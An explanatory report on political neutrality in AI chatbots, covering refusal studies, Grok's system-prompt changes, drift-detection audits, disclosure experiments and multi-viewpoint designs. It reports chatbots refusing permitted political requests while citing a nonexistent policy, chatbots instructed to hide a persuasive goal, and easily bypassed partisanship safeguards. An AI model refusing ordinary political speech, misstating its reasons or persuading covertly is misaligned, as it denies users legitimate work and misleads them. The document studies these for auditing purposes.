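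Foreign governments' restrictions may also affect American models. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, a body of experts that reviews content decisions by Facebook's owner, Meta, tested ten models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked the models in English for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments. Five of the places they asked about punish political criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five mostly don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones.

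The models also gave misleading reasons. Some refused to write a flyer criticizing the Saudi crown prince or China's president, citing a general policy against criticizing named leaders, but then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. As far as the Board could tell, no such policy existed. A user who saw only the refusal would think the model treated all leaders alike. When the Board asked for opinions, the models were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places. They often cited the danger to protesters, which would be a sensible warning for somebody in Bangkok, although the requests came from Australia.

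The Board couldn't determine why the models behaved this way. They may have learned it from their training text, or the companies may have been avoiding legal risk. The Board tested the models through developer interfaces, so the results may not match what users of the chatbot apps see. Calvert, who doubts the FTC's premise, calls this a real problem.

Governments can influence a chatbot without its maker's cooperation, because they influence the text it learns from. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study published in *Nature* in May. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy, it answered in English that China is not generally considered one and in Chinese that this depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. In *Model Audit*,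 a follow-up with newer models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the prompts. Such refusals often cited a policy of non-interference when the question was about a leader outside China.

A state's influence on the training text doesn't necessarily make chatbots repeat its propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), produced with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that popular chatbots mostly pushed back against foreign states' false stories. The AI summaries above search results did worse, but still pushed back more often than not. The May audit described by News Times found that chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35% of answers about foreign policy. Both findings can be true, because a chatbot can cite a state outlet for an ordinary fact or to reject its claims.

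### Replies to the argument

Defenders of neutrality can accept that every answer involves selection and still say that some chatbots are much more neutral than others. Exact neutrality may be impossible, as Fisher and her colleagues argue, but a model that refuses 60% of questions about Chinese politics is further from it than one that refuses none. The business version of Grok was more neutral than the public one. If critics treat every claim of neutrality as empty, they give companies no reason to make their chatbots more neutral and users no reason to prefer the ones that are.

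Another reply is that people quickly caught the changes to Grok. Users found the February instruction themselves, and the "white genocide" replies lasted only hours. But these changes were crude, and many of the results appeared publicly on X. Nobody knows how many subtler changes went unnoticed in private chats. The Times could reconstruct the July changes because it had the old system prompts, which many companies don't publish.

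Statistical tests could reveal some changes that users miss. Kröger and Barkett ask a chatbot the same questions several times on two dates and convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They average the lists for each date and calculate how similar the two averages are. They then shuffle the answers between the dates many times and recalculate the similarity after each shuffle:

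p = (shuffles that leave the averages no more similar than the real ones) / (all shuffles)

A statistical test can help detect whether a chatbot's answers have changed. If p is below 0.05, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In one experiment, hidden instructions told three models to believe a conspiracy theory without mentioning it, and the models were asked about politics in general. The test caught 185 of 186 such changes and raised 2 false alarms in 114 comparisons where nothing had changed. It doesn't show who made a change or whether it was political, so somebody still has to read the answers. It would also miss a slant that the chatbot had from the first day.

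A third reply is that the argument applies equally to the critics who make it. Vance and Molloy both object to hidden influence, but a chatbot configured to suit either of them would still select facts by somebody's standard. The argument gives no reason to prefer one configurer's politics to another's, so critics who only want to replace Musk's choices with their own can't rely on it. It is most useful as a case against letting any one configurer hide a standard or impose it on everybody.

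### When governments define neutrality

A government that requires neutrality also has to define it. The US officials who choose the questions for testing contractors' models and judge the answers influence what federal chatbots say. Their influence may be harder to see than a company's, because an answer that passes an official test for bias looks apolitical. If a company advertised that its model had passed, people might trust that more than the company's own claim that the model is neutral.

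The two roles can also overlap. The administration that requires agencies to buy neutral chatbots also runs the chatbot on America.gov, which stopped answering some questions about past elections after its answers contradicted the president. Nobody has shown that officials ordered the change, but an administration could defend such silence as neutrality.

The US order is narrower than China's rules. It covers only what the government buys, while China requires approval before a public chatbot can launch. American companies can also sell different models to other customers, challenge the rules in court and criticize them openly. But both governments use the language of truth and objectivity, so that language alone is little help in judging how much political control a rule allows.

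## Disclosure, outside audits and a choice of chatbots

If no chatbot can be fully neutral, companies could stop claiming neutrality and disclose how they configure their chatbots. Outside researchers could test chatbots for political slant, and users could get answers from several points of view, so that no single party decides what everyone hears.

### What companies publish

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a "constitution", which set out how each company wants its models to behave. Both have also published tests of political bias, and Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts. According to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), most developers keep their system prompts secret and instruct their models not to reveal them. Secrecy has some justification, since people who know a chatbot's exact safety rules can look for ways around them. But the 109 people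 Neumann and colleagues surveyed overwhelmingly wanted more openness.

When a company publishes its prompts, outsiders can see which political instructions it adds and removes. For example, after users found Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions, xAI added a line to its published prompt on July 15, 2025, requiring answers to come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

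But a system prompt doesn't show how a model was trained. Joan Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University, explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that the people who rate answers during post-training apply the company's written rules and their own judgment. Some companies also run separate programs that block requests or alter answers. Developers disclose only part of this, so outsiders usually can't tell what produced a particular answer. Federal agencies can ask vendors for more documents, but ordinary users can't see them.

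A published instruction may also not work as intended. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested Claude with Anthropic's public instructions on political even-handedness. Claude's tone became more similar on left-wing and right-wing topics, but its answers became less helpful by about the same amount, so its combined score hardly changed.

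A chatbot can change even while its published prompt stays the same. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had chatbots score 40 actions by recent US presidents twice a day for 30 days, from −5 (very harmful to the country) to +5 (very beneficial). On five days between September 15 and 21, 2026, Claude Opus 5 became noticeably more neutral. At its highest effort setting, it scored 14.3% of the actions as zero on those days, compared with 2.5% on the other days before September 22 and 0.2% afterwards. Anthropic's published prompt did not change during the experiment, so anyone relying on it to monitor Claude would have missed the shift. Vasilyev doesn't know what caused it.

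### Disclosure can weaken corrections too

Since August 2, 2026, European Union rules have required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether labeling a chatbot as an AI makes it less persuasive. They had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support rose by an average of 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. The label added little because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI.

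Another group saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points. People in it also argued back more and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. This is good evidence that users can use a disclosure about a chatbot's purpose. The effect might fade once people get used to such notices, and a company could falsely describe its chatbot's instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. These requirements would matter even more if disclosure became a legal defence, as the FTC proposes.

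However, making a chatbot less persuasive is only useful if it is persuading people of something wrong. Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison studied the opposite case in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, released in February 2026. Each of their 2,144 American participants held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The participants discussed this belief with ChatGPT, which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without making up evidence.

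Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. A stronger version of this warning added facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. A third group read that AI systems can be biased, but not in which direction, and a fourth read nothing.

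| Warning before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The 28% figure is fairly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 40%. The general warning had no detectable effect. Without a warning, 34.4% of participants fully reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest warning. The strongest warning also led people to write and argue more, so they don't seem to have simply stopped listening. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

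The facts about Altman were true, but the researchers could make the same chatbot look biased towards either party by choosing which ones to include. A disclosure can therefore be slanted too, and a company's political opponents can write one as easily as the company can. Even a brand name can make a chatbot look biased, as Grok's did in the survey experiment on fact-checks.

A rough calculation shows why a general warning could do more harm than good. Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers, nine of them right, and each moves a user's belief by 10 points. The right answers move the user 90 points towards the truth, and the wrong one moves the user 10 points away. A warning that weakens every answer by 28% prevents 2.8 points of error but loses 25.2 points of correction. The warning helps overall only if the chatbot is wrong more than half the time, or if the warning makes people more sceptical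 of wrong answers than of right ones. The experiment can't show whether warnings make people more sceptical of wrong answers, because ChatGPT always argued for the economists' view.

A narrower disclosure should avoid some of this harm. A notice such as "this chatbot has instructions to support the new stadium" gives users a reason to doubt what the chatbot writes about the stadium, but not what it writes about vaccines. No one has tested whether users would limit their doubts in this way. No participant in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study was warned that ChatGPT favoured their own party, so we don't know whether a warning would make people more careful with a chatbot that agrees with them. The answer would matter most if partisans were already choosing chatbots that share their views.

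### Comparing a chatbot with its past self

Outside auditors don't have to rely on a company's honesty, because they can collect a chatbot's answers and look for changes themselves. Kröger and Barkett's shuffling test compares the average meaning of a chatbot's answers on two dates. They adapted it from a test that detects whether somebody has copied a company's secret system prompt. For each topic, they had GPT-4o write five questions that would reveal a person's outlook without asking for it directly.

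An invented example shows how the test separates a real change from chance. An auditor asks a chatbot the same question about religion in schools three times in June and three times in July. There are 20 ways to divide the six answers into two groups of three. The gap between the June and July averages should be larger than the gap in most other divisions if the chatbot has changed, and typical if it hasn't.

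Six answers are too few, though, because the p-value can't fall below 0.1. Swapping the two months gives a difference of the same size, so at least 2 of the 20 divisions are equally extreme, even if the answers changed completely. With five questions, the auditor shuffles the answers to each question separately. There are then 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible combinations, so the p-value can be tiny. Shuffling within each question also prevents a difference between questions from looking like a difference between dates.

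The test did well when Kröger and Barkett made the changes themselves. It detected 222 of 231 system prompts that gave a model a religious outlook, with 3 false alarms in 69 comparisons where the prompt stayed the same. They also added a conservative Christian outlook to Grok 4's real system prompt, which is much longer. The test detected the change in all 37 comparisons that included it, with no false alarms in the 13 where the prompt stayed the same.

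Real monitoring would be harder. The test is so sensitive that a spelling mistake in a system prompt can trigger it. An auditor who ran the test daily on a single topic, at the usual threshold of 0.05, would also expect about 18 false alarms a year from a chatbot that never changed. A stricter threshold would reduce them but might miss small changes. Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to system prompts, so it is less certain how well the method would detect retraining or a change of search sources.

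Auditors also need a record of earlier answers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, recommends questioning chatbots daily or weekly on many topics, because researchers can't find out afterwards what a chatbot told voters before an election. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025), the MIT study, measured how far each day's answers had moved from a reference answer. Vasilyev reports that it found some sudden shifts that matched no known update. A later study, *Changing Tunes*, followed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to Vasilyev, it found a small drift to the right over 36 weeks, often when a company released a new model.

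Averages can hide a change in a chatbot's answers even when auditors have the old ones. Timoneda used scripted users with randomly assigned politics to ask Grok 3 and later Grok 4.3 about abortion, and scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). With refusals counted as 5, the two versions had similar averages, 5.10 and 4.72, but they treated liberals differently. When Grok 3 took a position, it tended to agree with users on both sides, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives, but its answers to strong liberals averaged between 3.9 and 4.7. Grok 3 is no longer available for testing, so the comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved the earlier conversations.

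### Finding a lean that was there from the start

Testing a chatbot for changes won't reveal a lean it has had since its release, so auditors need a different comparison to find it. Phan and colleagues gave models matching requests about 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. Another model then judged whether the two answers in each pair used the same tone and standards, and how helpful each answer was.

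In one pair, GPT-5.5 wrote a long criticism of Christianity but refused to write a general criticism of Islam, offering instead to criticize particular practices and movements. Neither answer would look especially odd on its own. The best commercial model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% for consistency of tone, compared with 38.0% for GPT-5.5 and 25.2% for Grok 4.3. Phan and colleagues raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3-14B, from 20.9% to 61.5% with about 1,000 training prompts, so developers can probably reduce this kind of slant if they want to.

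This method's weakness is that someone has to decide which subjects match. If one of two presidents had a worse record on unemployment, a fair chatbot should criticize that president's more harshly, but a judge looking for equal treatment might count this as bias. The method works best when the two requests differ only in which side they favour.

Chatbots may also treat users differently depending on their politics, and neither kind of audit will detect this if the tester never reveals any. Timoneda wants each company to report, for several topics, which users its chatbot answers, how much its position shifts with the user's politics, and what it communicates when it refuses. In Timoneda's tests, Claude took a position on abortion in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives but 3% of its answers to everyone else. A company could repeat the test with each release, and outsiders could check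 the results because Timoneda has published the scripts. Such a report would be more informative than a system prompt because it would describe how the chatbot responds to users.

### Several views in one answer

Even with disclosure and audits, whoever configures a chatbot still controls its answers. Ghosh and colleagues want to reduce that control with chatbots in which several characters answer at once. In their sketch, a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher reply side by side, so the user has to compare their answers.

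They draw on earlier work that distinguishes three ways in which AI could reflect a range of opinion. A chatbot could present all the reasonable views in each answer, adopt whatever values a user selects, or vary its answers so that, over many conversations, they match the spread of views in the population. These approaches would affect a political divide very differently. If 60% of people supported rent control, a chatbot of the last kind might argue for it in 60% of conversations and against it in the rest. Its answers would be representative overall, but each user might still hear only one side.

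Having several characters doesn't guarantee a range of views. A company could write a weak Skeptic who always loses. Characters who mostly agree may even be more persuasive than a single chatbot. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups of AI agents shifted people's opinions more than one agent did. Letting users choose the characters would limit the company's control, but users might choose only critics they find comfortable. Little evidence shows which problem would be worse, because researchers have mostly evaluated such systems with automated scores or expert ratings, not with ordinary users over time.

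A study of a simpler design gives some idea of how people might react. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes a news chatbot that offered eight headlines about climate change. Four reflected mainstream science, and four came from alternative sources, including some that called climate change a hoax. Users clicked a headline to read a short summary.

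Among 177 Americans, those with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted the chatbot more than those with weak ones and were more eager to use such a tool again. The researchers repeated the study with 58 people, grouping them by their beliefs about climate conspiracies, and got the same result. They suspect that conspiracy believers saw the chatbot as fair because it gave their views equal standing. This is plausible, but everybody used the same balanced chatbot, so the study can't show that balance was the reason.

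Trust also didn't make people read both sides equally. In the larger study, the two groups opened similar numbers of mainstream and alternative articles, but people with strong conspiracy beliefs spent significantly less time on the mainstream ones. Shreya Dubey, who led the research, warns that treating fringe claims as equal to scientific consensus could make misinformation look legitimate. A chatbot that presented several views only on questions of values would reduce that risk, but it might lose some of the trust that seems to have come from equal treatment.

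### Does choice lead to sorting?

Offering people several chatbots keeps one company from controlling every answer, but it also lets people sort themselves by political side. The table compares two cases. In the first, people choose between a left and a right chatbot in the same proportions as in the second experiment of He and colleagues, and each chatbot leaves out the facts that help the other side. In the second, one chatbot gives everybody both sets of facts.

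| What people would see | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chatbots: a fact that helps the left | 88.8% | 35.8% | 53 points |
| Two chatbots: a fact that helps the right | 11.2% | 64.2% | 53 points |
| One chatbot that gives both facts | 100% | 100% | 0 |

*An invented case based on the choices that He and colleagues observed.*

The last row is too optimistic, since the news chatbot's users didn't give both sides equal attention. But someone who skims a paragraph at least knows that the other side has an argument, which a partisan chatbot's user may never come across. Many people may also accept balanced answers, because participants in the study by Stray and colleagues approved of them almost as much as of answers written from their own side.

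Choosing among the mainstream chatbots carries less risk of sorting but offers less variety. Vasilyev compared five configurations of chatbots from Anthropic, Google and Mistral, and all five ranked the last four presidential administrations in the same order, putting Obama's at the top and Trump's second at the bottom. Pairs of configurations disagreed only 4.3% of the time about whether a particular action had been good or bad for the country. Vasilyev recommends asking a second chatbot, which is a reasonable way to catch an unusual answer but won't reveal a mistake or a lean that both chatbots share. Three of the five configurations were versions of Claude, so a wider selection might have disagreed more.

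Openly partisan chatbots add variety, but people who want one may not have to leave their usual product. Brookings found that most chatbots' safeguards against taking political sides were easy to get around; the exceptions were Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A chatbot with several characters could have the same problem if it let users switch some of them off. A conservative who silenced every liberal character, or a liberal who silenced every conservative one, would in effect be using a partisan chatbot. The design would better prevent this if it let users add viewpoints but always kept at least one that disagreed with them.
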